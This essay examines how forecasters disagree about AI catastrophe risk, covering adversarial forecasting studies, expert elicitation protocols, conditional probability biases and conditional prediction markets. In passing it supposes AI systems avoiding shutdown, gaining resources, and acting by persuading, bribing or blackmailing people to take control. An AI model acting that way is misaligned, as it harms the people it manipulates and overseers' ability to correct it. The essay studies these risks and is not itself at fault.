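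The two groups shared at least one interest when questions are ranked by median POM VOI. The evaluators' question comes second for the skeptics and is among the concerned group's top five for 2030, although the differences between most questions' scores are small and uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by absolute VOI instead, and found no overlap between the groups' top questions apart from each group's interest in whether its own side would change its mind.

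### Why economic growth was a weak crux

A question about US economic growth had no value to the median member of either group, though the researchers had expected it to matter because people who debate the future of AI often discuss its effect on the economy. More than half of each group thought the question irrelevant to AI risk. Many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and many didn't think 4% growth would be very surprising, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

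Both medians were also zero for five other questions, including whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. A question can score zero even when its topic matters. Both groups cared about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected to learn nothing from whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030. Ume thought such examples wouldn't be very hard to produce.

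The question about 15% growth by 2070 was a divergent crux. It was the most informative question for the concerned group, whose median forecast was 43%. The skeptics' median was 2%, and every forecast in the concerned group was higher than every skeptic's.

The forecasts of two concerned participants help to explain why:

| Probability of a catastrophe | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| If 15% growth happens by 2070 | 60% | 1% |
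| If it does not | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Today (implied by their other answers) | about 30% | about 10% |

Vincent saw such growth as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, partly because the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. If the growth had not happened by 2070, Stella would be more worried than Vincent.

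Six of the 11 concerned participants agreed with Stella that explosive growth would make them less worried. The skeptics think the growth almost certainly won't happen, and its absence would be bad news for people like Stella. Learning whether an event happens will generally bring two people closer only if they disagree about how likely it is and the more worried person thinks the bad news is more likely. Across both groups, ten people would be more worried if the growth happened, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that debates about explosive growth should focus more on what it would mean for the risk and less on whether it will happen.

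### The next thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups disagreed about the longer term. A participant suggested a survey on this, and the results surprised many readers. The skeptics' long-run worries were the main idea of the week in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

The survey defined a set of bad outcomes from AI. They were extinction, a fall of more than half in the human population, and a fall in well-being so severe that people in the median country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The median country's score was 5.7 in the period before the study.) Participants gave the probability that at least one of these would happen in each period:

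| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. (The skeptics' first three rows add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers don't have to be consistent with each other.) The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over the whole thousand years.

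This agreement depends partly on grouping very different outcomes together. For the period before 2100, the skeptics were mainly worried about well-being. Their median forecast was 4% that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state, and 2.5% that AI would do so without anyone intending it. Their medians for the different kinds of extinction add up to less than 0.1%, compared with 15.5% for the concerned group. The survey had no separate questions about each outcome after 2100, so we can't tell whether the two groups' totals of 30% and 40% refer to similar futures.

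The groups still disagreed when the question included disasters that some people would survive. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics.

Both groups agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the 11 skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

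The skeptics gave reasons for expecting such a long delay. AI might still need people for a long list of important tasks, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software, and an AI would need them to control things in the physical world. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive, which the skeptics gave a 20% chance of happening by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The concerned group replied that an AI could act through computer systems or by persuading, bribing or blackmailing people, and that AI as capable as humans would soon speed up its own development.

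The disagreement here is mostly about what happens between the arrival of powerful AI and the loss of human control. The medians from the 2022 tournament and the answers to Carlsmith's premises pointed to the same part of the argument. However, the 405-year figure may exaggerate the disagreement. The survey didn't specify whether humans would count as displaced if they willingly followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or if they gradually merged with AI. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard displacement as bad.

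### Different ideas of good evidence

The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, which would affect their opinions on much more than AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that complicated theories about the future usually turn out wrong. Blake compared predictions of AI disaster with earlier fears about overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. The concerned group trusted theoretical arguments more. They thought AI was too unusual for past technologies to be a good guide, and some pointed out that the arrival of humans had been disastrous for many less intelligent species.

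Both sides agreed that long chains of specific events are unlikely, but they applied this rule to opposite outcomes. The skeptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Soares made a similar point about Carlsmith's chain.

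The best numerical evidence for this explanation comes from the questions about whether people would change their minds. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would revise their views. If three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts at all. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

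If people whose judgment you trust change their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is a likelier interpretation than participants simply following their friends, though they couldn't rule out social pressure. It also helps explain why two months of discussion had so little effect. If you don't trust the other group's reasoning, you learn little about AI from its opinions, however clearly its members explain them.

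These questions still don't show where the mistrust comes from. The skeptics might have distrusted alignment researchers because they were suspicious of theory in general, or because they had looked at those researchers' arguments about AI and found them weak. The study team based most of its account of worldviews on what participants wrote, and it didn't ask the two groups about unrelated subjects. It has suggested running a similar study on another topic to see whether the same pattern appears. In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of other risks, which offers some support for the worldview explanation.

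### Objections and replies

The small number of participants is an obvious weakness. The researchers tested their rankings with simulated samples, as in the Conditional Trees study. The concerned group's top two questions, on 15% growth and on the alignment researchers, stayed near the top in almost every simulation. The skeptics' favourite question beat each of the others in about 75% of the simulations, but the order of most of their remaining questions was largely due to chance.

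The study also can't show how common either view is among experts, because the researchers picked people who disagreed strongly and could explain themselves well. Choosing participants this way was a sensible response to complaints that the 2022 tournament had lacked good advocates for the worried side. The concerned group's first forecasts ranged from 4% to 65%, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that there were probably many sets of views about AI risk instead of two.

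A more serious objection is that 2030 was too early a cutoff. Events over seven years may not reveal much about the following seventy, and the concerned group's most informative question resolves in 2070. The researchers accept this, but they wanted signals that people could check soon. They also point out that forecasters who start as low as the skeptics can't expect to change their forecasts much without being inconsistent.

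The researchers say better cruxes may exist and invite readers to propose some. But they doubt that any single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, because if one existed, people "would already disagree less". This isn't convincing, because in their own example Alice and Bob disagree by 39 points over a single question without either being inconsistent. The study shows only that participants didn't find such a question among the 37 they answered.

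Participants also judged each question separately, in effect filling in 37 trees with one node each. The evaluators' question might close 5% of a gap by itself, but nobody knows how much five or ten questions would close together. Adding up their scores would be wrong, because if AI systems can copy themselves, they are also more likely to be able to write and release new AI software. A tree with several nodes could have been used to estimate the combined effect, but each person would have had to give many more probabilities.

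Finally, the results depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and some of their answers cast doubt on this. The concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts within two months, mainly because governments and the public had started to pay attention or seemed likely to act. Their answers also changed when they had more time to think. One question described an AI disaster that killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by another about ten times as large. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the probability of a catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, below the 25% they had started with. Individual answers to the longer version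 ranged from 6% to 90%.

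## Can people give reliable conditional probabilities?

A value of information or a value of discrimination can be no more reliable than the conditional probabilities used to calculate it, and the two studies above give reasons to doubt those probabilities. Other fields have had to rely on experts' probabilities for much longer. Engineers, for instance, needed to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents before any had occurred, and their experience suggests which numbers in a forecast tree to trust.

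### Four protocols

*Structured expert elicitation* means asking experts for numbers by a fixed procedure that outsiders can check. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) traces part of the method's history to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which used expert opinion only semi-formally in its 1975 reactor safety study and adopted a more transparent process in later studies. Four protocols are now in wide use.

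In the *Delphi* method, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, sometimes over several rounds. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, anonymity protects the group from dominant personalities, but each extra round takes time and loses participants. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

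People filling in a tree could use Delphi to see one another's reasons without having to argue. However, Delphi's rounds are meant to bring opinions together, and Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that agreement among experts doesn't predict how well their panel performs.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the *classical model*, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Each expert gives a low, middle and high value for about ten such *calibration questions*. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and below the high value 95% of the time. Experts score well if their answers come close to this pattern and their ranges are narrow. The analyst then uses these scores to weight the experts' answers to the questions being studied.

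Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this method on data from 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted answers were better mainly because their ranges were narrower, though they were slightly less well calibrated.

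Much of the benefit came simply from asking for ranges. One calibration question was how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of 48 experts' middle values was 533, and the true answer was 200. When the analysts combined the experts' whole distributions and took the middle of the result, they came close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging middle values was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. The second ratio is a reduction in error of about 39%, though Cooke and colleagues call it 65%.

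Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues from data like these that analysts should never average experts' single best guesses. This objection doesn't apply to averaging the probabilities in a tree, because one probability describes the whole distribution for a yes-or-no event. In his data, larger and more diverse panels helped when the experts gave probabilistic forecasts.

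The classical model has other problems when applied to a tree. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the model often gives all the weight to one expert, which would remove the disagreement a tree is supposed to display. The scores may also depend heavily on the choice of questions. For a study of ice sheets, Nane and Cooke (2024) report in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

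The *IDEA* protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion to the Delphi method. Experts first research the question and answer privately, usually with a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. They then see everyone's answers, discuss them with a facilitator and answer privately again. The analyst averages the final answers, so the experts don't have to agree.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried this with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of stranded turtles. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and answers improved after discussion. Part of the improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which would have helped with the adversarial collaboration's question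 about AI evaluators, because Blake and others had pictured different events.

The protocol also works for yes-or-no questions. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, had five groups of five people judge whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The groups classified 84% correctly. This doesn't show that the protocol caused the accuracy, because a simple survey in an earlier project was 86% accurate on a different set of findings.

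*SHELF*, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private answers, but a facilitator then helps the experts agree on a single distribution. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) concluded that SHELF is more demanding but records the experts' reasoning and may give a more accurate answer. SHELF doesn't seem to have as large a collection of scored studies as Cooke's model. It would suit a team that needs one tree for planning, but IDEA is better for comparing skeptics with worried experts because the organisers can keep each person's final answers.

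Some researchers already use IDEA to study AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts to estimate each number in a risk model once for each level of AI capability. These estimates are conditional, much like those on the branches of a tree. But IDEA's good results on reefs and replications don't show how accurate these estimates are, because those tests didn't include conditional probabilities.

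### Judging how events are related

The evidence on conditional probabilities is less encouraging. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on how experts judge dependence, meaning how much learning about one thing should change their beliefs about another.

In one experiment, MBA students judged how pairs of quantities were related, such as height and weight or the prices of two shares. The experimenters compared six ways of asking for these judgments. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and was among the worst methods for getting answers that were consistent with one another. Asking for the probability that two things were both true was the least accurate method. Asking directly for the correlation worked better than asking for either kind of probability.

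Participants rate conditional and joint probabilities as the hardest kinds of question, and become more uncomfortable as the list of conditions grows. This is a problem for trees with several nodes, where the last question might begin "suppose that the first three events happened and the fourth did not". Yet conditional probabilities are among the quantities analysts most often ask for, because models such as Bayesian networks require them.

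Asking for correlations wouldn't solve the problem. People have an intuitive sense of the correlation between height and weight because they have seen many tall and short people, but nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes. The correlation between two rare events can also be tiny even when one makes the other far more likely. If P(U) is 0.1%, P(c) is 1% and P(U|c) is 2%, then c makes U 20 times as likely, but the correlation is only about 0.06.

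Organisers also cannot assume that people who are good at ordinary forecasts will be good at conditional ones. In a study of rainfall that Werner and colleagues discuss, the experts who were best calibrated on single quantities were not the best at judging how the amount of rain depended on how long it lasted. Applying Cooke's method to a tree would therefore require calibration questions about dependence as well.

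### Paths that seem likelier than their endpoints

Psychologists have identified several errors that could affect a forecast tree. The best known is the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high, even though relations are suspended in every case where both events happen.

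The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of themselves. A path through a tree can do the same. Someone who is asked for P(U) with no explanation may think of few ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and then find one when asked to imagine an accident in 2030. (Detailed scenarios can inflate probabilities too, as the section on scenario exercises describes.)

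*Support theory*, which Tversky developed with Derek Koehler, predicts a related error. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that listing an event's parts brings to mind possibilities that a general label doesn't. In an experiment they published in 1994, students estimated, on average, a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

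People tend to give an event a higher total probability when they are asked about its possible forms separately, which is called an *unpacking effect*. An organiser who asks about "an AI catastrophe" will probably get a lower number than one who adds up separate answers about engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons, loss of control and everything else. It is difficult to know which number to believe. The higher one may correct for forgotten possibilities, or it may come from slightly overestimating each named danger.

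People also confuse P(U|c) with P(c|U). In 1982, the physician David Eddy reported asking doctors about a woman with a breast lump that had a 1% chance of being cancer. An X-ray would come back positive for 79.2% of cancers and 9.6% of harmless lumps. About 95 out of 100 doctors in his informal sample put the probability of cancer after a positive X-ray at around 75%. The correct answer is 7.7%. They had apparently mistaken the chance of a positive result given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive result.

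Counting people makes the answer easy to see. Of 1,000 such women, ten have cancer, and about eight of them will test positive. About 95 of the 990 women without cancer will also test positive, so only about 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Werner and colleagues recommend asking for counts like these where possible.

The same confusion would distort Forecaster A's tree. A put the probability of a catastrophe, if the accident happened, at 30%. But the accident branch contributes 15 of the 20 percentage points in A's overall forecast, so the probability of an accident given a catastrophe is 75%. If A wrote 75% in place of 30%, that branch alone would contribute 37.5 percentage points. This is more than A's whole forecast of 20%, so comparing the two would catch the mistake.

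The check would miss the same mistake about A's red flag, an AI system seizing a country's nuclear weapons. A gave this a 0.1% chance of happening and thought it would raise the probability of a catastrophe to 90%. The reversed probability, that of a seizure given a catastrophe, is 0.45%. If A mistakenly gave that number instead of 90%, the answers would still be consistent with each other, but the seizure would seem to make a catastrophe much less likely.

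A person's sense of cause and effect can also distort their answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether it was more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Seventy-five people correctly said the two were equally probable. Sixty-nine chose the first and 21 the second. People seem to infer effects from causes more confidently than causes from effects. They may therefore overestimate P(U|c) when c is an early step in a familiar story about AI, and underestimate it when c is only a symptom of a deeper problem.

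### Very small probabilities

Skeptics' trees contain many probabilities well below 1%, and people have little practice with these. In a survey of the public linked to the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute got a median extinction risk of a few percent when it asked for percentages, but below one in ten million when it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events. Superforecasters are probably less susceptible to how a question is asked, because they work with probabilities regularly, but the survey is a reason to be careful when comparing one skeptic's 0.1% with another's 0.01%.

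Experience does little to correct such answers. Suppose one person gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 similar events and another gives 0.3%. The first expects one to happen and the second expects three, so even after 1,000 questions, luck could easily make the less accurate person look better. No such set of questions exists for extinction. After the tournament, the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed finding and validating better ways to elicit low probabilities among its research aims.

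Rounding alone can make a tree inconsistent when the probabilities are this small. Someone might believe that P(U) is 0.14%, P(c) is 50% and P(U|c) is 0.26%. These numbers are consistent, since the yes branch contributes 0.13%, which is less than P(U). Rounded to one decimal place, they become 0.1%, 50% and 0.3%, and the yes branch contributes 0.15%, which is more than P(U).

### When the answers contradict each other

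These examples all use the same rule. The worlds in which c and U both happen are some of the worlds in which U happens, so

P(U|c) × P(c) ≤ P(U)

Probabilities that obey this and the other rules of probability are *coherent*. Suppose a forecaster puts P(U) at 1%, P(c) at 20% and P(U|c) at 8%. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but together they are incoherent. They imply that P(U and c) is 8% × 20%, or 1.6%, which is more than P(U). They also imply that P(U|not c) is (1% − 1.6%) / 80%, or −0.75%.

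A survey could catch this while the forecaster is still answering. It could display the implied probability for the no branch, or ask for that probability directly and check whether the answers are consistent. It could also restrict the answers, so that a forecaster who had given 1% for P(U) and 20% for P(c) could enter no more than 5% for P(U|c). Werner and colleagues warn that such limits make questions less intuitive. The limits can also hide a useful inconsistency, since a forecaster who wanted to say 8% may have realised that 1% was too low.

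Another approach is to have people divide up all the possibilities at once. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, the forecaster would have put a catastrophe in ten and the event c in 200. If 8% of those 200 futures included a catastrophe, that would make 16, which is more than the ten in the whole set. In a 1983 experiment that Werner and colleagues cite, people who had trouble giving coherent conditional probabilities did much better when they filled in a table of joint probabilities. The seven superforecasters who filled in 16 combinations for McCaslin and colleagues used a similar method.

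If the forecaster is no longer available, an analyst can adjust the numbers. A common method is to find the coherent answers closest to the ones given. Here the probability of U and c together is 1.6%, but it should be no higher than the probability of U, which is 1%. The smallest change that fixes this, measured by squared distance, moves both to 1.3%.

The table compares this with two changes that the forecaster might make after seeing the contradiction.

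| | Probability of U | Probability of c | U if c happens | U if c does not happen | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1% | 20% | 8% | −0.75% | undefined |
| Smallest adjustment | 1.3% | 20% | 6.5% | 0% | 31% |
| Forecaster lowers P(U given c) | 1% | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 7% |
| Forecaster raises P(U) | 2% | 20% | 8% | 0.5% | 17% |

The automatic repair implies that the forecaster is certain there will be no catastrophe unless c happens, which they almost certainly don't believe. It also makes c look like an extraordinarily good question. The forecaster's own repairs give much lower scores, which differ by a factor of 2.5. When the purpose of a tree is to rank cruxes, it is worth asking the forecaster to make the repair.

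In 2009 Predd and colleagues proved that, under the usual scoring rules, any incoherent set of forecasts can be adjusted to a coherent set that scores better however events turn out. *Probability Contracts* (2026), a test of language models' probabilities, cites this as a classical justification for coherence. In our example, the adjustment reduces the total squared error on U, c and the two together in every possible outcome. But if there is no catastrophe, the error falls only from 0.000356 to 0.000338 (leaving out c, whose forecast doesn't change). The theorem also guarantees an improvement only in the total. In that same case, the new forecast for U itself, 1.3%, is worse than the original 1%.

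Larger contradictions within a person's probabilities leave more room for improvement. In a 2018 study, David Mandel and colleagues gave intelligence analysts a problem whose correct answer could be calculated. The analysts' average error fell by 61% after the researchers made each person's probabilities coherent and then combined them across people. Averaging often reduces error by itself, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to coherence.

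Coherent answers may still be wrong. Someone who puts P(U) at 90%, with 90% on both branches, is coherent even if the right figure is far lower. Research on language models in 2026 has begun to measure incoherence and inaccuracy separately. *Probability Contracts* uses invented worlds in which the right probabilities are known, so it can detect errors that all of a model's answers share as well as disagreements among them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that models become less coherent when a prompt contains irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability is about 70%. Averaging repeated answers helped only modestly.

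### Does breaking a question into parts help?

Estimating P(U) with a tree may be more accurate than guessing it directly, even though conditional probabilities are difficult to give. The evidence for this comes from ordinary questions. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students gave direct probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions. They also gave conditional probabilities based on a related event, which the experimenters combined into an overall answer for each question. In two experiments, the combined answers were more accurate and changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire.

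The proposed explanation is that combining several judgments cancels some of the random error in each and makes extreme answers less common. This would apply to any tree that averages a yes branch and a no branch. Averaging could help even if people are bad at conditional probabilities, as long as their mistakes on the two branches differ. The benefit might be smaller for questions about extinction, where the right answer may be extreme.

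A chain like Carlsmith's has no such protection, because it multiplies its steps. If a forecaster sets each of six steps 20% too high, the product will be three times too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors that run in the same direction. (The multiple-stage fallacy would be one example.)

The older evidence on multiplication comes from estimates of quantities. For example, people might estimate a national total by multiplying the population by an average per person. A 1975 study concluded that breaking up a question this way typically improves accuracy. MacGregor, in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed the results of two earlier studies and found that it improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and highly uncertain, but not on six others.

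In this research, "extreme" generally means a number in the millions or more, which people find hard to guess directly but can build from smaller numbers they know. The risk of extinction is uncertain, and a skeptic would call it extreme in a different sense, but people can't build an AI forecast from similarly familiar parts. Most people know roughly how many people live in a typical household, but they have no comparable knowledge of how often societies recover after losing control of an AI system.

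## Can conditional prediction markets supply the probabilities?

Most surveys pay people the same whether they think hard about a conditional probability or guess. A prediction market gives them a reason to be careful, because they lose money when they are wrong. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 75 cents, we can read the price as a probability of 75%, since anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying.

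### Bets that count on only one branch

In a conditional market, a bet counts only if some other event happens. Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, set out the payoffs. Suppose a contract on U, conditional on c, costs x dollars:

- If c and U both happen, the buyer receives $1.
- If c happens and U doesn't, the buyer receives nothing.
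- If c doesn't happen, the market cancels the bet and refunds the x dollars.

On average, the contract is worth P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × x. Setting this equal to the price x gives x = P(U|c), so the fair price is the conditional probability, however likely c is.

Another market can cancel its bets if c does happen, which gives P(U|not c). These two conditional markets and an ordinary market on c are enough to fill a tree with one node. If everyone traded on forecaster A's beliefs about the AI accident, the three prices would be 30 cents, 10 cents and 50 cents, and the overall probability of a catastrophe would again be 20%.

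Conditional markets can also work without refunds. The economist Robin Hanson's slides on *Conditional Markets* split $1 into four claims, one for each combination of two events, so that exactly one claim will pay. For A's tree, the claims would cost 15, 35, 5 and 45 cents, matching the probabilities of its four paths. The first two claims make up the accident branch and cost 50 cents together, so dividing 15 by 50 gives the first path's conditional probability after an accident, 30%. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post on the Manifold site, recommends this design over refunds.

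Traders in linked claims can also profit by correcting incoherent probabilities. The invented forecaster in the previous section gave U 1%, c 20% and U given c 8%, which implies a 1.6% chance that both happen, more than the chance of U alone. If these were market prices, a trader could sell the claim on both for 1.6 cents, buy U for 1 cent and keep at least 0.6 cents whatever happened.

### Hanson's markets and Metaculus's pairs

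In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson traces his idea of *decision markets* to an article he published in 1999. A company's board, for example, could compare the share price traders expect if it fires the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't. Hanson calls the idea *futarchy* when governments use it to choose policies.

A tree with several nodes would need many conditional markets, most of them with hardly any traders. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, addressed this thin-market problem for bets on every combination of several events. In the systems that followed, an automated market maker keeps a probability for each combination, and anyone can change a probability without waiting for someone to take the other side of the bet. Under the usual rule, a trader's holdings in each outcome change by

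b × ln(new probability / old probability)

where b sets the size of the stakes. Suppose b is $100 and a trader raises P(U|c) from 10% to 30%. The trader will gain $110 if c and U both happen, lose $25 if c happens without U, and neither gain nor lose if c doesn't happen. P(c) and P(U|not c) stay as they were.

If all L combinations start out equally likely, the sponsor of the market can lose at most b × ln(L). This maximum grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Thirteen yes-or-no questions have 8,192 combinations, but the maximum loss is 13 times as large as for one question.

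The computation is harder to manage. According to Sun and colleagues, systems that stored every combination of outcomes could handle at most about 20 related questions. Sun and colleagues instead stored the probabilities in a Bayesian network, which is efficient if there aren't too many links between the questions. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes algorithms for thousands of related events.

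The same team ran two public markets with money from IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (slides by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes both. DAGGRE covered foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims at a time and 300 users a month. It paid users a total of $3,000 a month, regardless of how well they forecast. At the time of the slides, SciCast, which covered science and technology, was about to open, and the team expected about 1,000 claims and 3,000 unpaid users a month. Both markets therefore had an actual or expected ratio of about three monthly users per claim, not counting links between claims. By the time of a talk by Twardy (2018), SciCast had closed and only a demonstration site remained.

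With so few users, many links may never receive a trade. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, explained that the market would usually treat all events as independent until somebody traded on a connection. So if P(U|c) equals P(U), traders may think c is irrelevant to U, or nobody may have considered the link.

People do trade on combinations when the subject interests them. Lahaie, Dudík and colleagues ran a market, described in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, that let users construct any of millions of predictions about the 2012 elections. Their bets produced detailed conditional estimates, but these users had to wait only months for the results.

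A market may not be needed for accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared markets with *prediction polls*, in which people state probabilities and the organisers combine them. The difference between the two methods was much smaller than the advantage of elite forecasters over less accomplished ones. But this comparison doesn't show whether either method gets the links between events right.

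Metaculus scores forecasts instead of taking bets. Metaculus (2023) introduced *conditional pairs*, which ask for the probability of a "child" event if a "parent" event happens and if it doesn't. In its example, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion in value by 2025. The site's users put the child at 56% if the parent happened and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecasts on the branch that occurs. Because there are no bets, no money has to be tied up or refunded.

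### A treaty that seems to raise the risk

Even an accurate conditional price can mislead people who use it to choose a policy. Suppose governments might sign an AI safety treaty, and are much more likely to do so if AI has become visibly dangerous:

| | Probability | Treaty | Catastrophe with treaty | Catastrophe without treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is visible | 30% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
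| Danger is not visible | 70% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The treaty lowers the risk in both rows. But in 1,000 futures with these probabilities, governments sign the treaty in 310, and about 50 of those (16%) end in catastrophe. They don't sign in the other 690, and about 50 of those (7%) also end in catastrophe. Well-informed traders would therefore price a catastrophe at 16 cents given a treaty and 7 cents given none. A government that read these prices as the effects of its choice would conclude that the treaty more than doubled the risk.

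The prices are far apart because danger is visible in 77% of the futures with a treaty and in only 9% of those without one. To find the treaty's effect, we hold the chance of visible danger at 30% in both cases. The risk is then 8.1% if governments sign and 12.5% if they don't. Statisticians write the 8.1% as P(U|do(treaty)), where "do" shows that it is the risk if we made the treaty happen, not the risk we would infer from seeing one signed.

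16% is the right number for measuring value of information, because people who heard that governments had signed should become more worried. But it can make it hard to tell what people disagree about. Someone might accept every probability of catastrophe in the table, and the 30% for visible danger, but think governments sign treaties for unrelated reasons, with a 31% chance of signing whether or not danger is visible. This person would put the risk at 8.1% with a treaty and 12.5% without one. They would seem to disagree with someone who gave 16% and 7% about whether treaties work, when they actually disagree about why governments sign them. Adding a node for visible danger before the treaty would make this clear.

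### Can a better market recover the effect?

Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999 and calls it *decision selection bias*. A 2015 forum post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, was an early full statement of it. The argument resumed in 2025, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight published *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Dynomight used an example with two coins to show that the problem remains even when the market itself makes the decision, which some people had hoped would remove it.

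Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads than coin B, but traders may discover before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and buyers will get $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. Buying B therefore makes sense at almost any price below $1. Bolton Bailey ran a real market like this, in which traders learned which way coin B lands 24 hours before the close, and they had bid B well above A.

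Hanson replied that the bias arises only when new information arrives after prices are set but before the decision is made. In Bailey's market, the prices were right by the close. Hanson recommends announcing a decision shortly before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, organisers can run a market before each possible decision date, with waiting as one of the options. These suggestions are practical for a company but would be much harder to follow for an AI treaty, because officials may have secret evidence of danger that they can't trade on, and negotiations are rarely decided at a single moment.

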